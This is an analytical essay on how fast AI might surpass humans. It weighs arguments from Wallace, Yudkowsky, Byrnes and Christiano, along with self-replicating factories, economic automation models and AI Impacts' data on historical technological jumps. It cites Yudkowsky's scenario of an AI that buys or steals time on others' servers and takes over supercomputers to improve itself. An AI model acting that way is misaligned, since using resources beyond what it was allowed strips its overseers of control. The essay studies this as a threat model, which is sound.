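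Another reader accepted more of Ruthenis's argument, agreeing that universality is a yes-or-no matter, but still rejected his conclusion. This reader expected the underlying properties, such as the complexity and generality of what a system has learned, to improve continuously until they pass some level at which the system becomes universal. Similarly, a child who grows a little every month will one day be able to reach the top shelf, without growing more that day than on any other. The reader thought it plausible that existing language models were already universal.

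Ruthenis replied that a universal system can keep building new ideas on its earlier ones without needing trial and error in the outside world to correct it at each stage. The reader accepted that this would be a new feedback loop but saw no reason for it to be much stronger than existing ones, such as better AI helping human researchers to make better AI. Ruthenis then suggested that existing scientific data might be enough to settle many open questions, so that a machine that only had to think would make faster progress than people who had to wait for experiments. He gave the example of protein folding, where AI systems had found better ways of predicting a protein's shape than people had worked out by hand.

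The protein example supports half of his argument by showing that data can contain more information than human scientists have extracted. But narrow systems extracted this information, so the gain was available before the threshold. If narrow systems make many such gains first, fewer will be left for the first general system to make all at once.

So Ruthenis's argument depends on a stronger premise than "general intelligence is a yes-or-no property". Either the abilities underlying that property must change abruptly, as in grokking, or the feedback that general intelligence permits must be much more powerful than the feedback that already exists.

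### Whether intelligence has to be a single number

The claim that AI will reach human level and then shoot past it seems to assume that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that they can't. They count a system as generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. By this definition, a system can be more or less generally intelligent in a huge number of separate respects.

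To combine all these respects into one score, somebody would have to list every kind of task and give each one a weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that one model might give an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different figure. Using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem. Humans are good at learning languages and bad at calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nothing about intelligence itself makes the first ability count for more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than any person at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others, sometimes within the same field.

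They also argue that an exponential curve of intelligence over time needs intelligence on its vertical axis, which is impossible if minds have no single order. This objection applies to any claim that intelligence itself will explode, and equally to Wallace's universal curve of capability, which also needs a vertical axis.

Yudkowsky and Soares had answered an earlier criticism of this kind in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they say their view doesn't depend on denying any of this. They argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans have far surpassed chimpanzees, and AI could surpass humans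 in a similar way.

The reply is sound but limited. If one swimmer beats another at every stroke and distance, nobody has to decide how much the butterfly counts, but the weights do matter when each swimmer wins some events. In practice, only a few abilities may be relevant. An AI that was hopeless at folding laundry but better than every human at AI research could still start an intelligence explosion, and skill at AI research is easier to define than general intelligence.

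Yudkowsky and Soares defend the possibility of a large gap, but a large gap can open slowly. Uneven abilities also fit Garfinkel's gradual account, in which machines overtake people at some tasks years before others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is any natural threshold in how widely a system succeeds, but this does not rule out the threshold Ruthenis proposes. His threshold concerns what a system could work out in principle, so a system could be past it and still perform badly at most tasks. He can therefore keep his yes-or-no property, but only by loosening its connection with performance, which is where he predicts a jump.

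### A new algorithm on existing computers

Perplexed, who had found the ambiguity in Wallace's thesis, thought that chances for an AI to improve itself by several orders of magnitude must be very rare. Where they did exist, Perplexed added, there was probably already a large "overhang". A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new algorithm could use at once. If someone discovers an algorithm that does the work of one engineer on one ordinary computer, and ten million such computers are for rent, the world could go from no artificial engineers to ten million as fast as people can rent the computers and copy the software onto them.

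Yudkowsky accused Wallace of ignoring a list of "inconvenient ideas" that included hardware overhang. The complaint extended the argument Yudkowsky had made in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He described a world in which computers get faster for years before anyone finds a general method of thinking, so the first AI to use one can take over supercomputers across the internet.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explained why existing hardware matters so much. He began with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one.

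Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the pile needed delayed neutrons, about 0.6% of the total, to bring *k* above one. Without them, *k* was only 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006 by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this and pulled out the control rod in small steps. Someone who simply extended the earlier graph of neutron levels would have had no warning of such rapid growth.

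Yudkowsky argued that the difference between prompt and delayed returns also applies to computers, though he said he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. An AI that designs a better chip has to wait for a factory to make it, but one that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, benefits straight away and can use the gain to look for the next one. He called an AI of this kind "prompt critical". In his scenario it vastly improves itself without any new chip factories, and by the time it has used up the easy gains, it is clever enough to build better hardware by other means.

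He compared this with two alternatives. In an "intelligence fizzle", each round of improvement brings so much less than the one before that progress soon levels off, which is roughly what Wallace's search argument implies for an AI improving itself. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed a view like this to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

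Wallace's post already contained an answer to the overhang argument. In raw computing power, he wrote, a chimpanzee "leaves our greatest supercomputers in the dust", and existing programs did about as well as one would expect from the available hardware and effort. If he was right, computers in 2010 had no spare capacity for a general intelligence to use. The disagreement therefore depends on how much computing power a good enough algorithm needs, compared with how much is available when somebody finds it. If progress comes from using ever larger computers, there is little overhang, because developers build each new system to use most of the hardware they can get.

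Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that the most important algorithm is still missing and needs very little hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. Groups of people can start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any higher intelligence. Byrnes wrote that language models couldn't yet do this without human help, and he expected that they never would.

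Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about a hundred million repeating units. The brain's design must be simple enough to fit into the genome. Eight billion copies of this one design have produced farming, science and space travel, although evolution never selected people for their ability to build rockets. Byrnes concludes that a far better learning algorithm than today's exists and that people could discover it.

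He expects such an algorithm to need about one gaming GPU (a consumer graphics chip), even to train an AI from scratch. He estimates that this is a thousand times less training than developers were giving language models in 2022. He also expects the world's existing chips to be able to run hundreds of millions of AIs that match a human in ability and speed, which would be a vast hardware overhang.

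Byrnes then argues that the last stretch of development would be short. He guesses that researchers would need between zero and thirty person-years of work to get from the first impressive results of the new kind of AI to a version that surpasses people in essentially every field. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. He expects the stretch to take two calendar years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that covers all of it.

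Byrnes argues that imitating human text makes language models useful early but limits them to what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far stronger than any human takes little more. So a brain-like AI would seem irrelevant for most of its development, and Byrnes thinks it probably wouldn't be on sale before it became superintelligent.

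Byrnes therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky as well as with the gradualists. Yudkowsky puts great weight on AI improving AI. Byrnes thinks that an AI good enough at research to do this would already be good at everything else, so the critical part would be over before recursive self-improvement made much difference. He expects a sharp takeoff because he thinks the remaining research is easy, whether humans or AIs do it.

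An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. These examples are weak, since nobody had spent billions of dollars looking for either. His comparison to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize, is stronger, because a proof might be elegant and still very hard to find. He considers the cortex his strongest argument, and it does show that a better learning algorithm exists, though not that one gaming GPU can run it or that the last stretch of development will be short.

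Readers pressed him on this last claim. One remarked that a thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting there took many years of research, and that the brain looks far more complicated. The same reader suggested that almost any kind of AI can combine imitation with learning from its own experience. If the new kind can, it may take over the language models' head start, become useful early and then improve in public. Another exchange was about whether a great deal of work might come both before and after the first impressive system. Byrnes answered that a system of this kind becomes impressive only when it is almost finished.

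Byrnes poses a fair challenge to people who expect a smooth takeoff. He argues that it would require an obstacle that takes a long time to overcome, one that lets the new kind of AI become impressive but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that obstacle would be. The most likely candidate is a long list of details that researchers have to get right one by one, as they did with language models. He replies that neuroscientists have already described the brain's details in a hundred thousand papers, which AI researchers could consult whenever they got stuck. In July 2026 he added that the usual story of language models improving through many small algorithmic advances is somewhat misleading. He thinks that, to the extent the story is true, it reflects language models' dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like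 AI wouldn't share.

All of this depends on his belief that language models won't reach superintelligence by themselves. He stated this without arguing for it and expected events to settle it "quite soon". He has continued to discuss brain-like AI as a qualitatively different next generation, most recently in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, which took place because a new coding agent's ability had surprised the interviewer. If language models reach superintelligence first, his main scenario fails. But he would still expect a sharp takeoff if they only discovered the new algorithm, and he said he wasn't sure he would even care who found it.

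## What self-replicating factories show

Wallace presented his factory analogy as a lesson from history. In the analogy, automation rises gradually and its last fraction may never matter. He wrote that the self-replicating factory had once been proposed as all-or-nothing but had turned out to be "about as far from binary as you can get". He accepted that such a factory must be possible in principle but thought it too far off to affect anyone's plans.

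### What the designers proposed

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on machines that reproduce. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe the version he imagined first, a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. An instruction tape directs it to pick up a part, check whether it is the right one, and throw it back if it isn't. The machine joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate, then copies its tape onto the duplicate's blank tape and switches the duplicate on. Von Neumann later gave a formal proof for an abstract version made of cells on a grid.

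In the first version, the parts are supplied, and they are quite complicated. Von Neumann pointed out that anyone could make the problem trivial by choosing complicated enough parts. For example, a robot might only have to push a fuse into a second robot that was otherwise complete. So we can say whether a machine can copy itself only after deciding what it may start with. JGWeissman's threshold needs a similar decision, because a machine that does all of its own thinking might still rely on textbooks and computer code that people wrote.

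In 1979, a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports the group's estimate that this would take 6,000 years with ordinary machinery and less than twenty with machinery that could replicate itself. The gap is large because ordinary machinery's output would stay at about 170 tons a year, whereas machinery that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years.

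The following summer, a NASA study team designed a factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". Its robots would dig up lunar soil and pave the ground, and its three main sections would extract chemical elements, make parts and assemble them. After a year of setting up, the seed would produce 100 tons of its own components each year. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that output could reach about a million tons a year within ten years if all the finished machines helped build the next ones. They called the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude estimates. The team had picked the one-year replication time as a trial value.

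These designers treated self-replication as a matter of degree. Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, spoke in 1979 of a "replicating or nearly self-replicating machine". Freitas and Zachary wrote that workers on Earth could run the lunar factory by remote control, or that people could live inside it and help it reproduce. The team also planned to develop the technology in stages. Robot arms would first assemble copies of themselves from ready-made modules, then from smaller and smaller parts, and finally build the machines that make the parts. Wallace was therefore unfair to the best-known proposal, though its designers, like him, expected gradual progress.

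His claim that full replication proved to be very far off has less support, because nobody funded an attempt to build it. Frosch thought the development would take a decade or so, but NASA's next leadership chose not to fund it. Freitas and Merkle also quote a colleague who remembered an engineer trying to set up a prize for the first self-replicating system. Robotics managers replied that replication was too difficult, would take too long and "was not necessary anyway". The last reason is close to Wallace's own view that a factory's owner gains little by removing people as long as they can supply whatever the factory lacks.

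### Closing the gap

Closure is the share of its own parts and work that a self-replicating factory can supply without outside help. Freitas and Zachary divide it into matter, energy and information, so a factory that makes all its parts but relies on instructions from Earth still lacks full closure. They cite earlier studies of space manufacturing in which 90–96% closure was considered attainable. The remaining 4–10%, which they call "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

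A missing part can matter far more than its weight suggests. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* lists the yearly inputs of a planned space factory that would import only 4,900 of its 150,000 tons from Earth, or about 3%. Most of the imports were parts for microwave tubes and voltage converters. The smallest item was 21 tons of dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its useful electrical properties. Dopants made up only 0.014% of all inputs, but the factory could not make silicon electronics without them.

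The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil its factory would have to process for each ton of new machinery. Suppose 95% of a machine consists of common elements, which ten tons of soil can supply, and the other 5% is a rare element that requires a thousand tons. A factory that processes ten tons gets all of the common elements and a hundredth of the rare one, so its closure is just over 95%. To reach 100%, it has to process a hundred times as much soil.

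The team's own figures followed this pattern. Closure passed 90% at between 2 and 14 tons of soil per ton of machinery. Full closure took 2,984 tons for machinery made of the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry, but only 45 tons for a lunar design that used 18 elements. The last few per cent required far more soil unless the designers found a way to do without the rare elements. Alex Ellery's more recent lunar design takes this approach further by making robotic spacecraft from about ten basic materials, though it still imports salt from Earth for its chemistry.

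A new machine that fills one gap may contain parts that the factory can't yet make. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires *x* new kinds on average. Those new kinds require *x* more each, and so on, for a total of 1,000/(1 − *x*). The total is 2,000 if *x* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *x* is 0.9. If *x* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can never achieve closure, as Freitas and Zachary point out. Industry as a whole has passed this threshold, since the world's machines, with people running them, make all the world's machines. Nobody knows how small a set of machines could do the same.

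### Machines that still need people

On Earth, replication has gone furthest with RepRap, a project that began at the University of Bath in 2005 to develop 3D printers that print most of their own parts. The project puts the share at 70%. It has shown in experiments that a printer could also make its own circuitry, but not its electronic chips. A later model, the Snappy, reached 73% by volume, partly by replacing belts and bearings with printed gears.

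Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 of these machines after two and a half years. If they all descended from one printer, the population had doubled about every two and a half months. It grew this quickly even though the printers couldn't make almost a third of their own parts, because owners could buy those parts cheaply and assemble the printers themselves. The designers had intended people to assemble and maintain the printers in return for the useful things the printers made. One company, Prusa Research, now has a large room of printers making parts for new printers, so replication has become one step in an otherwise ordinary business. These printers are a very strong example for Wallace's argument.

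Factories have followed a similar course. In 1980 the Japanese machine-tool maker FANUC announced a plant where robots would build robots "virtually without human intervention". According to Freitas and Zachary, the plant would start with 100 supervisory staff and an output of $70 million a year, and would have 200 staff when output reached $300 million. That was less than a tenth of the usual workforce. In a more ambitious Japanese government study from the 1970s, ten people would do the work of about 750.

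Some manufacturers now run production lines for long periods with nobody on the factory floor, but people still repair the equipment and build the next plant. The robots also depend on parts that are hard to make. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *How fast could robot production scale up* that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025, with output doubling every six months. It finds that most components wouldn't hold back further growth. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The supply of reducers would currently cap production at roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. At the recent pace, production would reach this limit in about two and a half years, although Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it.

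### What the last per cent is worth

Suppose a lunar factory can import only 10 tons of parts a year. If its closure is *c*, imports make up 1 − *c* of everything it builds, so it can build at most 10/(1 − *c*) tons a year.

| Closure | Most that 10 tons of imports a year can support |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 tons |
| 90% | 100 tons |
| 95% | 200 tons |
| 99% | 1,000 tons |
| 99.9% | 10,000 tons |
| 100% | no limit from imports |

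Going from 90% to 91% raises the limit by only 11 tons, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 500 tons. For labour, the same formula gives the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of the work that machines do. In the Japanese study, each worker produced 75 times as much with 98.7% automation.

The limit on output rises steeply near full closure, but someone watching the factory may not see a jump. Suppose two lunar factories each produce 100 tons in their first year and can double their output every year. One has 99% closure and the other has 100%. Both produce 200 tons in the second year, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. In the fifth year, the first factory reaches its limit of 1,000 tons and stays there, while the second produces 1,600 tons and keeps growing. Full closure makes no difference until the factory would otherwise have reached its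 limit. Even with full closure, space limits growth, since about three billion seed-sized factories would cover the Moon.

The limit also depends on imports being scarce. A factory on Earth with 99% closure could produce a million tons a year if it bought 10,000 tons of parts, an ordinary purchase. This is why the gap mattered so little for RepRap. A small gap matters much more on the Moon, because every ton of imports needs a rocket. *Are self-replicating machines feasible*, a study of lunar replication, therefore treats near-complete closure as the most critical issue. AI research resembles the lunar case if the missing part is the judgement of a few experts, because their number can't double every year.

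The shape of growth also depends on how quickly the remaining human share of the work shrinks. Suppose machines do 90% of a job, so the same staff get 10 times as much done as they would without machines. If machines take over another percentage point each year, the multiple reaches 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and in the tenth year staff no longer limit output. This pattern ends in the kind of break JGWeissman had in mind. If machines instead take over half of the remaining human work each year, going from 90% to 95%, then 97.5%, output doubles every year and some human work always remains. This is the steady exponential growth Wallace expected.

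The lunar soil figures support the second pattern, because each further gain in closure was harder to achieve than the one before. But a new design can suddenly make the last part of closure easier, as the switch from 84 elements to 18 did on paper.

### An almost fully automated economy

Economists have reached similar results for whole economies. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled an economy in which people and machines divide many tasks between them. They assumed that plenty of one task's output can't easily make up for a shortage of another's. Tasks that are essential but hard to improve, which economists have more recently called weak links, then hold back growth. They showed that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can stay steady even as automation approaches 100%.

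In models of this kind, the limit depends on how far one task can replace another. If production needs every task in fixed proportions, unlimited machines multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *a*), as before. If tasks can partly replace each other, the limit is higher. For example, if a 1% change in the relative price of two tasks shifts their relative use by 0.5%, the limit is 1/(1 − *a*)², which at 90% automation is 100 times instead of 10. If tasks can replace one another easily enough, there is no limit even before machines can do everything. A small remaining human share may therefore hold back output a great deal or very little.

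*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is a self-described rough research note from the research group Forethought on what would happen to physical industry once AI can do all mental work. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly. In its first stage, people still do the manual work, but AI directs them. They suggest that this could make workers about twice as productive and organizations about three times as effective, and could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would increase physical output about tenfold, which they expect within a few years.

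In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. The third stage is much more speculative. It relies on nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale.

A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the second-stage robots would need a little over three years to match what AI-directed workers had achieved in "a few" years. Someone living through the transition might not notice any difference in speed. But the first stage ends when there are no more people to direct and no more mistakes to correct, whereas the second can continue until it meets some other limit. This scenario includes the gradual approach Wallace describes, but the removal of the last workers is still important.

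Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates a similar speed from economic statistics. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that standard data on American industry imply that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He explains in Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* that he uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, including the steel and power that go into making more machines. From these tables, he calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labour cost nothing. Binder says the result holds under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and that a shortage of raw materials wouldn't be a hard barrier.

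His estimate deserves more weight than the NASA team's similar figure, which was only a trial value. But he starts from an economy that already needs no human labour, so his estimate describes what might follow that threshold and can't show how abruptly the economy would reach it.

### Where factories and AI research differ

A self-replicating factory can keep building the same machines, whereas AI research has to keep finding new improvements. This may be why Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill say, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. If new ideas become harder to find, a fully automated AI laboratory could still slow down, while the lunar factory would keep doubling until it ran out of room or materials.

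Self-replicating factories and AI research also differ in how people supply what the machines can't. A lunar base can store a year's supply of ball bearings and fit one whenever a machine needs it, but a laboratory can't stockpile human decisions, because a decision about the next experiment usually depends on the result of the last one. If an AI finishes its part of a project in an hour and then waits a day for someone to approve the next step, making the AI faster hardly helps. A small amount of human work can therefore slow AI research out of proportion to the hours it takes, and removing it would then matter more than we would expect from the factory analogy.

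People could reduce the delay by giving broader instructions and checking less often, just as RepRap's owners bought whatever parts their printers couldn't make. This works while the gaps are few and mistakes do little harm. But if the machines do a thousand times as much work and still need help with 1% of it, they need a thousand times as much help. More people can provide it until the work needs more experts than exist.

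The hardest parts also tend to be the last that a self-replicating system can make for itself. Microelectronics were on the list of vitamin parts in 1981, and RepRap's printers still couldn't make their own chips decades later. The last human tasks in AI research may be just as hard to automate. Going by Lambert's remark, work that depends on the intuition of the best few researchers may be one example. If the last task took a long time to automate, machines would have time to improve at all the others, which would make automating it more valuable.

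What happens after that depends on how easily the solution spreads. If someone finally worked out how a lunar factory could make its own chips, the factory would still have to build the equipment, and each new generation of factories would then take about a year. An AI that acquired the last missing research skill could pass it on to every running copy within hours, at least if the skill worked well from the start and didn't require much more computing power.

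## Past jumps in evolution, weapons and board games

Wallace admitted that his rule, the curve of capability, had failed once. Over five or six million years our ancestors' brains grew about threefold, and he guessed that the way they worked improved by only a modest percentage. Under his rule, these changes should have produced a somewhat cleverer ape, but they produced a species that dominates the world. People who expect a breakthrough in AI often cite this case, along with the atomic bomb and AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players.

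### From chimpanzees to humans

Humans have only about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, a small change in hardware. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts cell nuclei in dissolved brain tissue, estimates that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Estimates for chimpanzees are around 28 billion, with six or seven billion in the cortex. The difference in total neurons is 1.6 doublings. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so it takes about 28 doublings to get from its neuron count to ours, and science and industry appeared only with the last 1.6.

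The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. African elephants have about three times as many as humans, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. One count found 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human figure.

In Wallace's explanation, chimpanzees lacked what he called symbolic intelligence. He thought the chimpanzee had been a "staggeringly lopsided" starting point, better than any machine at perception, movement and social reasoning. But chimpanzees trained in sign language could not parse a sentence as well as the text adventure games on a Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s.

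Yudkowsky called chimpanzees "complete packages designed for an environment". He also objected that Wallace had only asserted that no other jump of this kind exists, and suggested that an AI modifying its own code might be one. The commenter XiXiDu replied that nobody had offered any support for a second jump either. Both criticisms are fair, because one case proves that such jumps can happen but is almost no evidence of how often they do.

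XiXiDu also doubted that the genetic change was small, since humans have some 40 to 45 million DNA bases that chimpanzees lack, or about 1.4% of the human genome. But much of the genome has no known function, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the difference affects the brain.

Several people in the thread thought that human success came from collective abilities more than from individual intelligence. Perplexed argued that language made culture possible, and that humanity owes its position to "greatly increased collective smarts". Another commenter thought that the decisive advantage was the ability to share knowledge extremely efficiently. AI Impacts considers it unclear whether humans succeed because each person is vastly more intelligent than an ape or because groups of people are.

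The timing supports the cultural view. People with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only around 12,000 years ago and industry a few centuries ago. Most of the growth in human power over the world therefore came long after brains had stopped growing, as each generation built on what earlier ones had learned.

Wallace agreed that language mattered, and said this was why adding it to a chimpanzee had such a dramatic effect. But if humans advanced mostly by accumulating knowledge, their case is a weak precedent for a single machine that suddenly becomes brilliant by itself. It is a better precedent for many machines that pool what they learn, though still an imperfect one, because today's language models learn from human writing and so begin with much of the culture that early humans had to build.

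Christiano gives a different answer in *Takeoff speeds*. He points out that evolution was selecting chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for making technology or doing science. Humans are also better at the tasks that matter for survival and reproduction, but their lead there is much smaller than in technology and science. Once tools and learning from others became advantageous, evolution could quickly improve abilities it had not been selecting for. But AI developers aim for usefulness all along, so the human case doesn't undermine his expectation that weaker versions of a powerful AI will come first.

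If this is right, AI Impacts notes, someone aiming for human-like success could have produced a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat less capable. *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species from Indonesia, may have been close to this. It had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's and apparently made stone tools. AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to brain size. If extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it before they reached human level, leaving no easy improvement to cause a jump.

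Christiano's argument is persuasive for abilities that developers want and know how to train, but weaker for abilities whose importance they haven't noticed. A company can train a system only on what it can measure, so it may do as little to improve an ability that its tests leave out as evolution did to improve the ability to make technology.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas for jumps, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They also offered bounties of $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover.

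For each case, the researchers chose a measure, collected historical records and judged whether progress so far looked linear or exponential. They expressed each departure from that trend as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate, and called it large if it exceeded a hundred years. Because many old records are sparse or erratic, they also made a subjective judgement about whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

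The study found 88 departures of more than ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and all 14 came from ten events.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
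| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
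| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years of its history, so if AI behaved like the average trend, the chance of one in any particular decade would be about 1%. The 1% figure is more relevant to whether AI will jump just as it reaches human level, because that question concerns a short period rather than the technology's whole history.

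The sample is a poor guide to technology in general because the researchers went looking for jumps. They regard their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, though in some cases they examined only a short period and may have missed some jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, warned that much of the data seemed unreliable, but she would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events. She concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought.

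A forecaster looked through the histories of 50 technologies, a sample he considered random enough, and thought that 12 had plausibly had a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, or about 4 in 50. This is much lower than AI Impacts' 12 in 38, as one would expect if AI Impacts had chosen promising cases, but his estimate rests on quick impressions instead of measurements.

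The result also depends on the choice of trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on a linear or exponential trend it was about 400 years early. But the size of the British navy's largest warships had been growing along a curve that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The ship never filled its holds and was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

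Jumps were much more common in trends about a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other trends. The 16 single-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The first transatlantic telegraph shows how narrow a feature can be. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that jumps are rarer in measures people care a lot about because people search hard for improvements, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find.

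This helps the gradualists, since AI companies compete intensely on how useful their systems are. But two other findings help their opponents.

Gradual progress can cause a sudden jump in a record when a technology must pass a threshold before it can compete. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. It would have been about six years ahead of the trend for Atlantic crossings, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes became faster year by year without affecting the Atlantic record until 1919, when one had the range to cross and did so about four times as fast as the best liner.

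JGWeissman's argument about the last human step has this structure. However, an AI that can do half of a researcher's work is already useful, while an aeroplane with half the necessary range was no use for crossing the Atlantic non-stop. Anyone who followed the range and speed of aircraft instead of the Atlantic record could also have foreseen the aviation jump. Grace makes the same point about ballistic missiles, which have to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted a leap in speed when their range became long enough.

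Jumps also often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even if the jump were modest.

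### Nuclear weapons

Wallace argued that the atomic bomb, the best-known example of a technological jump, was hardly a jump at all. He accepted that nuclear explosives hold about a million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, but said that people care about the effect. The atomic bombs killed an estimated 90,000 to 166,000 people in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki. Firebombing killed about 42,600 people in Hamburg in 1943 and over 100,000 in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. He added that the atomic bombs had required 130,000 workers and two billion dollars, and that the United States still couldn't produce them quickly in large numbers.

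AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures explosive power relative to the same weight of TNT. Explosives improved from around 0.5 to around 2 on this scale over about a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 in 1945 with nuclear weapons. That figure is based on the weight of the whole bomb. The Nagasaki bomb weighed over four and a half tons but contained only about six kilograms of plutonium, and per kilogram of plutonium it was over three million times as powerful as TNT.

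After about two doublings in a thousand years, the field gained eleven more with one weapon. The 7,000-year figure reflects both the slowness of earlier progress and the size of the leap. In a technology that doubled every year, eleven doublings at once would be an eleven-year discontinuity, barely moderate on AI Impacts' scale. So the rarity of hundred-year jumps is less reassuring in a fast-moving field such as AI, where even a jump of a few years could be an enormous gain.

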